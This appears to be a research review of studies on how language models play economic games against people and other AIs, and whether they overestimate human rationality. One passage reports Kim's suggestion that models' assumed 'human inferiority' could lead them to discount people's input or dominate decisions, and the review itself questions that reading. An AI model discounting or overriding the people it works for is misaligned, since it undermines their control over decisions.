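| | Ultimatum offer | Dictator gift |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 45% | 31% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37% | 39% |
| GPT-4o | 34% | 46% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 28% | 14% |
| GPT-4 | 23% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 20% | 4% |
| **People** | **19%** | – |
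| Kimi K1.5 | 6% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2% | 8% |

(The paper's own list of model identifiers gives GPT-5 for the first row and Claude Opus 4.5 for the row labelled Opus 4.1, so those two labels may be wrong.)

Half of the models offered more when the other player could refuse. The clearest case is Opus 4.1, which gave away almost nothing as dictator but a fifth of the money as proposer. The increase looks like an allowance for rejection. GPT-5.1 also offered more as proposer, but it gave away nearly a third even as dictator, so much of its 45% offer may be generosity. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave slightly more when nobody could refuse, so its offers can be explained without any expectation about responders.

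The behavior of GPT-4 and Kimi K1.5 is harder to explain. Both were generous when the other player had no say, but much less generous when that player could punish them. Polachek and colleagues interpret this as the models failing to tell the two games apart.

The instructions may be partly responsible. Andersen and colleagues wanted to see how people respond to low offers, so they wrote instructions that encouraged proposers to make them. They explained that a responder who wants money should accept any positive amount, so the lowest offer would earn the proposer the most. This probably helps explain why the human proposers offered 19%, about half the usual average. The models read the same explanation in the ultimatum game, but only a shorter version in the dictator game. A model that follows instructions closely would treat the ultimatum text as advice to offer 1 rupee.

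DeepSeek-R1 most often offered a single rupee, the textbook answer, but in two examples that the paper prints, it offered 5 of its 20 rupees. In one, its written reasoning mentioned that people often reject offers below 20%. In the other, it noted that "the prompt is telling me to assume that the responder is rational", then alternated between 1 and 5, occasionally considering 8 and 10, before settling on 5. At least in these examples, the model had information about how people tend to respond but showed uncertainty about whether the question called for using it.

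Its average offer of 4% is therefore weak evidence that it expected people to accept anything. The low offers from Gemini 1.5 Pro and Kimi K1.5 are weak evidence too, because those models were given the same instructions.

The effect of a small change to the prompt supports this reading. Both versions of the prompt began by telling the model to respond as if it were human, and one repeated this just before asking for the offer. According to the paper's regressions, the repetition raised Kimi K1.5's offers by about 30% of the sum, Opus 4.1's by 21% and GPT-4's by 15%, while it lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 7%. If the offers reflected a settled expectation about what other players will accept, repeating an instruction shouldn't change them this much.

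The models' offers also changed with the size of the sum in ways that are hard to explain by any belief about how people behave. Andersen and colleagues found that responders reject low offers less often when more money is at stake, and that proposers offer a smaller share, falling from 24% of 20 rupees to 12% of 20,000. A model that judged this correctly would also offer a smaller share as the sum grew. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro did so consistently, and it started at 6%. Opus 4.1 offered 23%, 37%, 8% and 14% as the sum rose. Those offers would make sense as responses to the risk of rejection only if people in the original study had become less tolerant of low offers, then much more tolerant, then less tolerant again.

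### Bargaining with an assigned personality

Another way to study the question is to prompt a model to think about the other player before it moves. Psychologists call the ability to work out what others believe and want "theory of mind". In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) used such prompts in 2,700 bargaining games over $10. They tested six models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, and each model bargained with a copy of itself.

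The "prosocial beliefs" in the title are greedy, fair or selfless personalities that the prompt assigned to each side. They describe what an agent wants for itself, not what it expects from the other player, so the study can't show whether models expect too much cooperation. It does show how much an instruction about motives changes a model's offers.

The models mostly followed their instructions. Fair proposers opened with an offer they labelled fair in 848 of 900 games, and greedy proposers opened with one they labelled greedy in 896 of 899. But the greedy proposers ended up with only 60 to 64% of the money on average, close to the 60% that an ordinary human proposer asks for. Yadav and colleagues had expected at least 70%, and suggest that training models to be cooperative may limit how selfishly they can act. They didn't test this explanation by comparing the models with versions that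 lacked the training.

They also compared five ways of preparing a move: answering directly; thinking step by step; reflecting on the model's own beliefs, desires and intentions; inferring those of the other side; and combining the last two. They then measured how far the model's behaviour was from what they expected of a person with the assigned personality.

| Preparation | Change in proposers' distance | Change in distance of accepted offers |
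|---|---|---|
| Step by step (the comparison case) | 0 | 0 |
| No reasoning | −0.14 | +0.26 |
| Own mind | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Other side's mind | −0.16 | −0.03 |
| Both minds | −0.14 | −0.25 |

Negative numbers mean a model came closer to the expected behaviour. For proposers, thinking about the other side gave the best result, but it was barely better than not reasoning at all, and ordinary step-by-step reasoning did worst. For responders, considering both sides helped more, and answering without reasoning did clearly worse than thinking step by step. Most of these effects of reasoning disappeared when Yadav and colleagues reanalysed the data with a method that accounts for correlations between results within a simulation, but the effects of the assigned personalities mostly remained.

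In this study, "closer to people" means closer to targets that Yadav and colleagues chose from the literature. Under these targets, a greedy proposer should ask for at least 70%, a fair one for 50% and a selfless one for no more than 30%. Nobody measured how people given these personalities would behave, so a good score mainly shows that a model played its assigned character as the researchers pictured it.

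The rules also differed from those of the usual ultimatum game. Bargaining could continue after a rejection, for up to five rounds. A responder who turns down $2 in the first round may be waiting for a better offer, and only a rejection in the last round gives up money for certain. Acceptance rates from these games therefore can't be compared with those of people who had only one chance to accept.

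### No test yet of what models expect people to accept

None of these bargaining studies had a model make offers to real people and state how likely they were to accept. Aher, Arriaga and Kalai had models play the responder. Polachek and colleagues collected offers but had no responders and didn't ask the models for predictions. Yadav and colleagues had models write down what the other side might believe and want, but the other side was also a model. They checked whether this reasoning was consistent with the model's moves and personality, but not whether it described the opponent correctly.

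A researcher could fairly easily make the missing measurement by asking a model how likely a person is to accept each possible offer from 0 to 10, in a separate conversation from the one in which the model makes its own offer. Comparing the model's answers with people's decisions about the same offers would show whether it expects people to be more or less tolerant than they are. Multiplying people's acceptance rates by the share kept, as in the example above, would show how much money the model's error costs.

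## Do language models treat AI opponents as more rational than people?

Most of the prompts discussed so far described the other players as people or didn't describe them at all. In October 2025, Kim ran beauty contests that varied only whether the opponents were described as "humans", "other AI models" or "AI models like you". The 4,200 guesses came from 13 OpenAI models, 10 Anthropic models and 5 Google models. Reasoning models ran at their highest reasoning settings.

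### Twenty against people, zero against AI

For 21 of the 28 models, the guess clearly depended on the opponent. The median for this group was 20 against humans and 0 against both other AI models and AI models "like you". Kim sorted all 28 models into three profiles. The last three columns show the range of the models' median guesses.

| Profile | Models | Humans | Other AI models | "AI models like you" |
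|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to 0 against AI | 12, including o1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.5 to 22 | 0 | 0 |
| Lower against AI, but mostly above 0 | 9, including GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.9 to 22 | 1 to 15 | 0 to 11 |
| No distinction, or an irregular one | 7, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0 to 50 | 0 to 50 | 0 to 50 |

Four of the seven models in the last row had the same median for every opponent. GPT-4.1 nano stayed at 0, and the guesses of GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Haiku looked like stock answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's median fell only from 17 against people to 15 against other AI models, and the difference was not statistically significant. The other two, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite, guessed much lower against other AI models than against people, but Kim put them in this group because their medians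 rose again against models "like you", by half a point for Flash and from 3 to 15 for Flash-Lite.

Of the 28 models, only GPT-3.5 Turbo guessed higher on average against other AI models than against people.

The further drop when the opponents are models "like you" is much smaller. Kim reports that 20 of the 21 models in the first two profiles averaged lower in that condition, but those profiles exclude models whose medians rose, which were placed in the third. Among all 28 models, 23 averaged lower, and the mean difference was about 1 point. There is probably a small effect, but it is less consistent than the result for the 21 models suggests.

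The exact wording of the prompts is also uncertain. The versions printed in the paper say "other AI models" and "AI models like you", but the results section describes the opponents as "advanced AI models" and "advanced AI models like you". If the prompts included the word "advanced", it could have lowered the models' guesses.

### How good were the guesses?

A guess of 20 in a large group is the best response to an expected average of 30. It would have come close to winning against students in earlier experiments, where the winning guess was about 24 for Nagel's students and 19 for the first-years, but it would have been too high for game theory audiences, where about 12 would have won. So most of these models did not overestimate how deeply ordinary people reason in this game. Only GPT-4.1 nano, with a median guess of 0, typically guessed as if people would reason all the way to 0.

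Alekseenko and colleagues also tested two of the models, telling each that it had the same skills as its opponents. GPT-4o averaged 21.2 against Nagel's students in their study and 20.7 against unspecified humans in Kim's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 17.8 and 18.4, respectively. The sentence about equal skills seems to have made little difference in the standard game, at least for these two models.

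The guesses against AI opponents were less accurate. The models correctly expected AI opponents to choose lower numbers than people do, but many overestimated the difference. The targets below are those that would result if one copy of each tested model played its average guess against "other AI models".

| Group | Average guess | Target |
|---|---|---|
| All 28 models | 8.6 | 5.8 |
| The 21 models that clearly distinguished opponents | 4.9 | 3.3 |
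| The 12 models that went straight to 0 | 1.6 | 1.0 |

A guess of about 6, not 0, would therefore have won against the full set. This estimate is rough because it compares the median guess with a target calculated from means. It also depends heavily on three older models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which contribute more than 40% of the total.

Using only medians gives nearly the same answer. If each of the 28 models guessed its own median, the target would be 5.2. Claude 3.7 Sonnet would win outright with a guess of 5, and the 13 models that guessed 0 would get nothing.

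The prompt didn't say which AI models were playing, so a model that expected only recent reasoning models had good reason to guess close to 0. The twelve models in the first profile would have been nearly right about one another but wrong about a group that included older and smaller models.

Kim concludes that the models have "strong priors about human inferiority in strategic reasoning", and suggests that this could lead them to discount people's input or dominate decisions, though the study didn't test how models work with people. In the beauty contest, students stop reasoning earlier than these models predict other AI models will, so it is reasonable for the models to predict higher numbers from people. Their predictions were also more accurate for people than for one another.

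### Self-awareness or a familiar association?

Kim defines self-awareness as the capacity to adjust strategic reasoning to the type of opponent, and concludes that 21 of the 28 models have it. This definition is about behaviour, not conscious experience. A writer on the economics blog Marginal Revolution called the paper's results interesting but still disagreed with the term "self-aware".

The definition is too broad, because a model can guess 20 against people and 0 against AI without using any information about itself. A chess player can similarly prepare differently for a computer than for a child by using what she knows about them, without any insight into herself. Nearly all of the effect that Kim found is this kind of difference in guesses between human and AI opponents.

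A simpler explanation is that the word "AI" in the prompt leads models to recall the textbook solution. In most explanations of the game, perfectly rational players choose 0 and real people choose higher numbers, often around 22 or 33. A model that associates AI with perfect rationality would answer 0 for AI opponents and something near 22 for people. Against people, ten of the 21 models had medians between 21 and 22, just below 22.2, the second step in the textbook reasoning.

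Teo's results with the older Qwen 2.5 models show that a phrase in a prompt can change a model's moves without the model working out what the phrase implies. In a public goods game, the 32-billion-parameter model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game might continue indefinitely than when it had a fixed length. This is sensible, because cooperation is easier to sustain when players don't know which round will be the last. But the same model usually kept contributing even in an announced final round, so it responded to the type of game described but not to which round it was in.

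Kim argues that the extra drop in guesses against models "like you" points to self-modelling, because the word "AI" was already in the other prompt. Of the study's results, this one bears most directly on self-awareness. The drop is small, but models that already guess 0 can't go any lower. However, "like you" could also hint at the opponents' skill. A model that has found the equilibrium and reads that its opponents are similar can infer that they will find it too. The only thing it needs to know about itself is that it has just solved the puzzle.

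Most of the models that stayed above 0 didn't play as if their opponents would choose as they did. Only 0, the equilibrium, is a best response to players who choose the same number. Claude Opus 4.1's median guess against models "like you" was 7.75, which is a best response if those models average about 11.6. Its own guesses in that condition averaged 7.2, so if it was choosing a best response, it expected models like itself to reason less deeply than it did. This makes it hard to accept Kim's reading of the results as a ranking in which each model places itself above other AI models.

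Models may guess lower against AI because they expect other AI models to settle on the famous answer so that everyone ties, not because they expect rational opponents. Kim's prompt didn't say what a tie was worth, so the guesses fit either explanation.

### Other tests with copies

In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), models tried to give the same answer as the other player in one task and a different answer in another. When told that the other player was an identical copy, most models agreed with themselves more often in the first task and less often in the second. A fixed association with the word "copy" would be unlikely to produce these opposite changes, so this is better evidence than a low guess in the beauty contest that models can use an opponent's similarity to them.

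Results from a public goods game are less consistent. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 235B in games of 20 rounds. Each round, two players received 10 points each and chose how many to put in a shared pot, which the game multiplied by 1.6 and split equally. Each player earned 16 points if both contributed everything and 10 if neither contributed. A model that believed it was playing a copy of itself would have a reason to contribute, because the copy would probably do the same.

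The prompts described the opponent either as "another AI agent" or by the model's own name, although in the two-player games the opponent was always a different model. When both players had instructions to maximise their own points, all four models contributed about 2 to 3 points more per round if the prompt gave the opponent their own name. When both had instructions to prioritise collective welfare, using their own name lowered all four models' contributions by 0.4 to 2.8 points.

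Long and Teplica then reworded the prompts, stopped asking for reasoning and stopped repeating the opponent's identity every round. For selfish pairs, the increase shrank to about half a point or less for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 and became a decrease for the other two models. In another test, with four real copies of Claude Sonnet 4, the model's own name raised contributions under the collective instructions, the opposite of the first result. The name clearly affected play, but if the models held a stable belief about copies, the effect should not have changed direction between tests.

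A more direct test is whether models can predict their own answers before giving them. *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs* found limited success, and suggests that all but one of the models may have used another strategy to compensate for being unable to model themselves. The textbook association explains most of Kim's pattern, and any self-modelling probably explains only a small part.

A researcher could separate the two explanations in the beauty contest by naming the opponents. A model with accurate information about how AI models play should guess much higher against GPT-3.5 Turbo than against o1, while one that relies on the association would guess about 0 against both.

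### People also choose lower numbers against language models

Barak and Costa-Gomes asked the same question about people in a paid experiment in April 2024. Seventy-two students played first against other students and then against ChatGPT and Claude. Because the same students played both versions, the comparison doesn't depend on one group reasoning more deeply than another. The students received no feedback until the end.

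The students' average choice fell from 29 against people to 23 against the models. Half of the students chose a lower number against the models, by an average of 18.2 points, while about 38% chose a higher one, by an average of 7.3. The number who chose 0 rose from 3 to 11. Without the zeros, the averages were 30.5 and 27.2, so much of the shift came from a few students who switched to 0, the equilibrium.

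Practice may also explain part of the shift. Every student had played several contests against people before facing the models, and could have understood the game better by then. In three of the four sessions, the matching contest against people came late in the sequence, when students had already had some practice. In those sessions, the difference was only 4.1 points and no longer statistically significant. The share choosing 0 still rose from 5.6% to 16.7%, but that increase narrowly missed significance.

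Barak and Costa-Gomes also wanted to know whether the strongest reasoners were the ones who changed their play. They counted a student as having high reasoning ability if she met three conditions:

- She chose 0 in at least one of two two-player contests, where it is the dominant strategy.
- She chose a winning number when she could see the choices of eight computer players.
- Her choice in a two-player contest was consistent with her own predictions of what other students would do.

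Twelve students, or 17%, met all three. They were more likely than the others to choose 0 against the models, although the paper's figures for how many did so are inconsistent. One passage implies that 4 of the 11 students who chose 0 belonged to this group, while the breakdown of their reasons implies at least 6. Either number is more than the 2 we would expect if ability made no difference.

When asked to explain their choice, six of the eleven wrote that the models could reason their way to 0 or already knew similar tasks. Four expected the models to cooperate so that everyone would share the prize. The six and the four each included three students from the high-ability group. They gave their reasons after choosing and weren't paid for accuracy, so some may have come up with them only then.

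ChatGPT actually chose 50, and justified it as a common strategy known as the "centipede game", which is an unrelated game. Claude also chose 50. When two opponents choose the same number in this game, any lower number wins, so the experiment couldn't penalise students for wrongly expecting 0. A student who thought only that the two models would choose the same number therefore had a good reason to choose 0, without expecting them to be rational or cooperative.

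People don't always change their play against language models. In *Not Yet* (2026), people entered tournaments of Colonel Blotto, a game in which players divide a fixed supply of troops among several battlefields and try to outnumber their opponent on as many as possible. Adding strategies submitted by language models to the pool of opponents made little difference to how people played. One possible reason is that Blotto has no simple equilibrium move like 0, so someone who expects a model to play perfectly still has to work out how to divide their troops.

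### When each side expects equilibrium play

Suppose ten players, some people and some language models, all expect the others to choose 0. They all choose 0 and split the prize, so they were all right about each other's choices. But nobody can tell whether the others reasoned their way to 0, remembered it from a textbook or were trying to cooperate. The twelve models in Kim's first profile would be close to this situation if they played one another.

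The expectation can reduce a player's winnings when someone else doesn't share it. If one of the ten players chooses 50, the target rises to 3.3. The nine players at 0 still win, but any one of them could have won the whole prize by choosing 3 instead.

People currently seem more likely to expect equilibrium play from models than models are to expect it from people. Some students expected it from models, but most of Kim's models expected people to stop well short of it. Suppose a student plays against two models that both guess 20 because they expect ordinary human play. If she chooses 0 because she expects the models to do the same, she is wrong about them but still wins, whereas she would lose if she chose 23, the average in Barak and Costa-Gomes's experiment.

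In the beauty contest, these mistakes only change who gets the prize, but in the sequential prisoner's dilemma they can leave both players worse off. Suppose Ann moves first and defects because she expects Ben to defect whatever she does. Ben might have cooperated if she had, but he answers her defection with his own. Each earns 1 point instead of 3, and Ann can't find out that she was wrong about him.

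## Why would a language model overestimate people's rationality?

The clearest evidence that language models overestimate people's rationality comes from choices between gambles, which involve no opponent. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked five models from 2024 to predict people's choices in 9,831 such problems. At least 15 people had answered each problem.

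Suppose someone can take $4 for certain or a 50% chance of $10. The gamble's expected value, the average it would pay over many tries, is $5, so someone who always maximises expected value takes the gamble. Liu and colleagues measured how closely people's choices, and the models' predictions of those choices, correlated with this rule. The correlation was 0.48 for people's choices. The table gives the correlations for the models' predictions, with and without chain of thought.

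| | With the rule, no chain of thought | With the rule, chain of thought | With people, no chain of thought | With people, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3 Opus | – | 0.76 | – | 0.58 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.28 | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.61 |

When two sets of two-way choices are each split about evenly, a correlation of r between them means that they agree in (1 + r) ÷ 2 of cases. GPT-4o with chain of thought therefore predicted the option with the higher expected value about 97% of the time, while the people in the comparison chose it about 74% of the time.

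Without chain of thought, every model followed the rule less closely than people did, so excessive rationality does not explain why those predictions were poor. The formula that best fitted GPT-4 Turbo's answers was a mixture in which the model sometimes ignored the probabilities.

A model that always predicts the most likely choice will look more consistent than a group of people who disagree. This explains little of the result, because Liu and colleagues also asked for the percentage of people who would choose each option, and GPT-4o's answers with chain of thought still had a correlation of 0.85 with the rule. The wording of the prompt is a bigger problem, because it described the person as choosing "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received", which, taken literally, is a good reason to calculate expected values.

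In another test, GPT-4o predicted the choices of women and men of various ages, and then those of a monkey. With chain of thought, its predictions for the six human profiles had correlations of 0.96 to 0.97 with the rule and 0.53 to 0.55 with people's real choices. Its predictions for the monkey had correlations of 0.87 and 0.63, so they matched people's choices better than its predictions for humans did. Random errors alone would have made that match worse, which suggests that GPT-4o could predict some human departures from the rule but didn't do so when asked about a person.

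Researchers have proposed several explanations for such errors, and more than one could be true.

| Proposed cause | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Edited training text leaves out people's mistakes | Models trained only on text already expect too much rationality |
| Models learn the equilibrium from texts on famous games | The error shrinks when the game is new or disguised |
| Step-by-step reasoning replaces prediction with solving | The error grows when a model reasons before it answers |
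| Models inherit people's tendency to see others as rational | Models misjudge people in the same way as people misjudge one another |

### Edited training text

Liu and colleagues suggest that models overestimate people's rationality because editors remove mistakes and fallacies from books and news articles. But plenty of text describes people making mistakes, and *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) argues that models copy the biased behaviour described in such text, even when the description includes a warning that it is a bias.

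If edited text caused the error, it should already appear in a base model, which has only learned to continue text. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 base models with their aligned versions, all open-weight. Developers had trained the aligned versions further to follow instructions and give answers that people approve of. The comparison covered 10,050 human decisions in repeated bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and matrix games, and used the probabilities each model gave to the possible moves, without any written reasoning.

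The base models predicted people's choices in repeated games better than the aligned models did in 213 of 235 comparisons. Apparently they had learned a good deal from text about how people retaliate, return favours and build reputations, and the later training made them less likely to use it. The aligned models predicted better where there was no history of play, in 57 of 71 comparisons on one-shot games and 62 of 90 on choices between lotteries.

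In the one-shot games, people's choices had a correlation of 0.62 with the Nash equilibrium. The average was 0.41 for the aligned models' predictions and 0.28 for the base models'. Further training moved the predictions towards equilibrium, but even the aligned models didn't predict more equilibrium play than people showed, at least by this measure. (Random errors also lower a correlation, so the models may have expected more rationality than these figures suggest.)

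These results count against edited text as the main cause, though they don't test it directly. A direct test would require training two otherwise identical models, one on edited text and one on unedited text.

### Famous games and their answers

Some models give stock answers in the beauty contest, and most failed to adapt when p was 4/3. Both findings suggest that models learned their answers from texts about the game. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) describes a similar pattern, with perfect accuracy on textbook games and much worse results on games with newly generated payoffs.

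However, a famous name can also lead a model away from the equilibrium. *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) identifies a circuit, a set of connected computations inside a model, that suppresses equilibrium play when the prompt names the prisoner's dilemma. The circuit no longer has this effect when the prompt uses neutral labels. This may be because texts about the prisoner's dilemma contain so many arguments for cooperation.

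Familiarity with a famous gamble doesn't always make a model's answer more rational. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave models classic questions from psychology. Six were about preferences, and several of those were choices between gambles. Claude 3 Opus gave the typical human answer, which conflicts with the standard theory of rational choice, to four of the six. The older Claude 2 did so for only one. But on ten questions about judging probabilities and evidence, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all of them correctly and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro only two.

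Bini and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback made the newer models' preferences more like people's, but they didn't test this. The models may also have reproduced published results from their training data, since textbooks report what most people chose in these gambles. A model that does this would give the usual human answer to a famous gamble but the equilibrium in a famous game.

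A stricter test changes the payoffs so that the remembered answer no longer works. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) does this in the 11-20 game by awarding the bonus for exceeding the other player's request instead of undercutting it. A model that still undercuts is relying on memory. To find out whether it also misjudges people, researchers would have to ask it what people would do under the new rules.

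Few of the thousands of gambles in Liu and colleagues' study could have a well-known answer, so familiarity can't explain their main result. GPT-4o could match the rule 97% of the time only by working out, at least roughly, which option was worth more.

### Solving the problem instead of predicting the person

A model that reasons about a gamble may calculate the best choice and then give it as the prediction. That would explain why chain of thought raised GPT-4o's correlation with the rule of choosing the highest expected value from 0.28 to 0.94. But chain of thought also raised the correlation with people's real choices for every model tested with and without it. Calculating expected values helped because people usually choose the option that pays more on average, but the models failed to allow for the times when people don't.

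Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested whether the reasoning itself causes the errors in *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*. They trained Qwen 2.5 7B on gambles from the same collection, rewarding it when the percentages it gave after reasoning were close to people's real choices. Then they removed the final percentages from the trained and untrained models' reasoning texts and had each model make a prediction from the other's text. The errors below are the square roots of the paper's mean squared errors, so 26 means that predictions were typically about 26 percentage points off.

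| | Own reasoning | The other model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 26 | 15 |
| Trained model | 12 | 26 |

When given the untrained model's reasoning, the trained model predicted no better than the untrained model had, so the error carried over with the text. The trained model may have partly copied the answer, since a text can make the answer obvious even without the final numbers. Zhu and colleagues also didn't report whether the untrained model's errors came from expecting too much rationality.

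Reasoning before answering is therefore not harmful in itself, and what the model reasons about seems to matter more. The model trained on human choices still calculated expected values, but it also considered how much people dislike risk. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the human choices with those of an imaginary player who always maximises expected value, the model learned to write mostly about expected values.

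*OmniSimulator* (2026) reports that switching on the built-in reasoning of Qwen3 models brought little or no consistent improvement in how well they simulated users, and that the models often wrote generic justifications. *Diversity Without Fidelity* (2026) distinguishes "solvers", which find the right answer to a strategic problem, from "samplers", which reproduce the range of things people might do. In its simulated negotiations, models were already poor samplers before reasoning was switched on.

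The closest follow-ups with newer models test the models' own choices rather than their predictions about people. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) finds that models follow expected value much more closely with reasoning switched on. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) offered models either a 50% chance of 20 tokens or a smaller number for certain. GPT-4.1 was indifferent when the certain amount was 7.57 tokens, below the gamble's expected value of 10, so it was risk-averse. GPT-5.6 was indifferent at 9.49 tokens, close to the expected value. Built-in reasoning was off in these runs, although some prompts asked for an explanation first, so newer models may not need long reasoning to choose close to expected value.

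Claude Opus 5 was an exception, remaining more risk-averse. Mikaelson and colleagues conclude that greater size doesn't inevitably make models risk-neutral. A model that maximises expected value in its own choices may still correctly predict that people don't, so these studies can't show whether 2026 models repeat GPT-4o's mistake about people.

### Do models inherit the assumption from people?

People also tend to treat others as rational when interpreting their choices. Liu and colleagues tested whether models do the same, using an experiment by Jern and colleagues (2017). Participants saw 47 choices between bags of sweets and ranked them by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular colour. Someone who takes a single black sweet over a bag of four others probably likes black a lot, but a choice reveals nothing about preferences if only one bag was available.

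The participants' ranking correlated at 0.98 with the ranking from a formula that assumes people usually choose what they value most. With chain of thought, GPT-4o's ranking correlated at 0.97 with the participants' ranking and 0.95 with the formula's. Without chain of thought, its correlation with the participants' ranking fell to 0.65. When the bags contained electric shocks instead of sweets, GPT-4o's correlation with the participants' ranking was 0.87 with chain of thought.

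GPT-4o interpreted these choices much as people do, but it needn't have learned this from them. Assuming that someone prefers what she chose is a sensible way to solve the puzzle, and two good solvers will produce similar rankings. The similarity fell without chain of thought, which fits this simpler explanation.

A better test would compare a model's predictions about gambles with people's predictions about the same gambles. Liu and colleagues didn't collect the human predictions. They cite Faro and Rottenstreich (2006), who found that people expect others to be closer to risk-neutral than they really are. GPT-4o errs in the same direction, but nobody has compared the sizes of the two errors on the same problems.

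In the beauty contest, people seem to make the opposite error and underestimate how much others reason. A model that had inherited their view would guess too high, so this can't explain why models guess too low. Inheriting people's views also can't explain why GPT-4 overestimated cooperation in the sequential prisoner's dilemma, where people's predictions were nearly right.

### From gambles to opponents

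A model can predict people's choices correctly in gambles but not in games, or the reverse, because the two tasks differ. The prompt for a gamble states the probabilities, so the model only has to predict how someone will respond to them. In a game, the person's choice depends on what she expects others to do.

GPT-4o, for example, expected people to maximise expected value in nearly every gamble, yet its average guess against people in Kim's beauty contest was close to what would have won against students. Shapira and colleagues' comparison of base and aligned models also shows how little the two tasks have in common, because alignment training improved predictions about lotteries but worsened predictions about repeated games.

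"Rational" also has a narrower meaning in the gamble study than in game theory. Someone who prefers a certain $4 to a 50% chance of $10 may understand the odds but dislike risk, which economists don't consider irrational. A model that predicts she will gamble may be misjudging her preferences rather than her reasoning.

This mistake would hardly matter in a beauty contest with a single prize. Players either win or they don't, so even someone who hates risk should choose the number most likely to win. It could matter in the ultimatum game, where a cautious proposer may offer more than the amount that would earn her the most on average, because she wants to be sure of a deal. A model that assumes she ignores risk would predict too low an offer, even if it were right about her reasoning.

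## Do language models learn how an opponent plays and act on it?

In a repeated game, a model can correct a wrong assumption about the other players by watching what they do, which it can't do in a one-off game. If it makes a bad move in a later round, it may not have learned how its opponent plays, or it may have learned but not acted on what it learned.

### One bad move, three explanations

Suppose Ann and Ben choose separately, on ten evenings, between football and ballet. Ann prefers football and Ben prefers ballet, but an evening apart is worth nothing to either of them. Economists call this game the Battle of the Sexes. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, had models play it with these payoffs:

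| | Ben: football | Ben: ballet |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: football** | 10, 7 | 0, 0 |
| **Ann: ballet** | 0, 0 | 7, 10 |

If Ann thinks Ben will choose football with probability f, football earns her 10f on average and ballet earns her 7(1 − f). Football is her best response if f is above 7/17, or about 41%.

Now suppose Ben alternates, starting with football. Ann earns 85 points over the ten evenings if she alternates with him and 50 if she always goes to football. On the eighth evening, Ben is at the ballet and Ann is at football. She could have ended up there in three ways.

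| Failure | What Ann expects before the eighth evening |
|---|---|
| Not inferring the pattern | Ben chooses football about half the time, in no particular order |
| Not revising a belief | Ben chose football on the first evening, so he will probably choose it again |
| Not best-responding | Ben will choose ballet tonight |

If Ann has missed the pattern or is stuck on an old belief, football is the best response to what she expects. If she expects ballet and goes to football anyway, she has a belief-action gap. She chooses football in all three cases, so anyone who infers her belief from her move will conclude that she thought Ben was more than 41% likely to choose football. Asking her to predict Ben's choice before each evening would reveal a belief-action gap, and her answers over time would show whether her belief was changing.

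Ann might also be holding out on purpose. If Ben gives in as a result, she earns 10 points an evening instead of the 8.5 she averages by taking turns. So in a repeated game, acting against one's own prediction for the next round may not be a mistake if the other player will react to it.

### GPT-4 predicts a pattern that it doesn't follow

Akata and colleagues tested GPT-4 and four other models of its time, including Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B. In the Battle of the Sexes, they paired GPT-4 with a program that alternated as Ben does. GPT-4 chose its own preferred option in all ten rounds. It did the same when the researchers renamed the options, replaced points with dollars or coins, or changed the story describing the game.

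They then asked GPT-4 to predict the program's next move. It predicted the alternation correctly from round 5 onwards when it was playing, and from round 3 when it was only watching a game between two other players.

GPT-4 scored 50 points, 35 fewer than a player who matched the program in every round would have scored. It lost 14 of those points in rounds 2 and 4, before it could predict the pattern. It lost the other 21 in rounds 6, 8 and 10, when it could predict that the program would choose the other option but didn't choose it too. Most of the loss therefore came from failing to act on its predictions, unless GPT-4 was holding out for the program to give in.

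Akata and colleagues next had GPT-4 predict the other player's move before choosing its own. With this prompt, it began to alternate in round 5 and matched the program in eight of the ten rounds, worth 71 points, the same score it would have earned by acting on its earlier predictions. The prompt may have helped by adding the prediction to the text the model read before choosing, or by making it reason first, since GPT-4 otherwise had to answer with a single token.

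The same prompt helped when GPT-4 played people. In an experiment, 195 people each played ten rounds of the Battle of the Sexes and ten of the prisoner's dilemma, against either the ordinary GPT-4 or the version that predicted first. In the Battle of the Sexes, the two players matched more often when GPT-4 predicted first, and the participants scored more. In the prisoner's dilemma, the two players cooperated slightly more often, but the participants' scores didn't change significantly. Participants were also more likely to think that the version that predicted first was a person. The reported scores are only the participants' own. GPT-4 may have gained less than they did, because when it gives way in the Battle of the Sexes, it earns 7 points and its partner earns 10.

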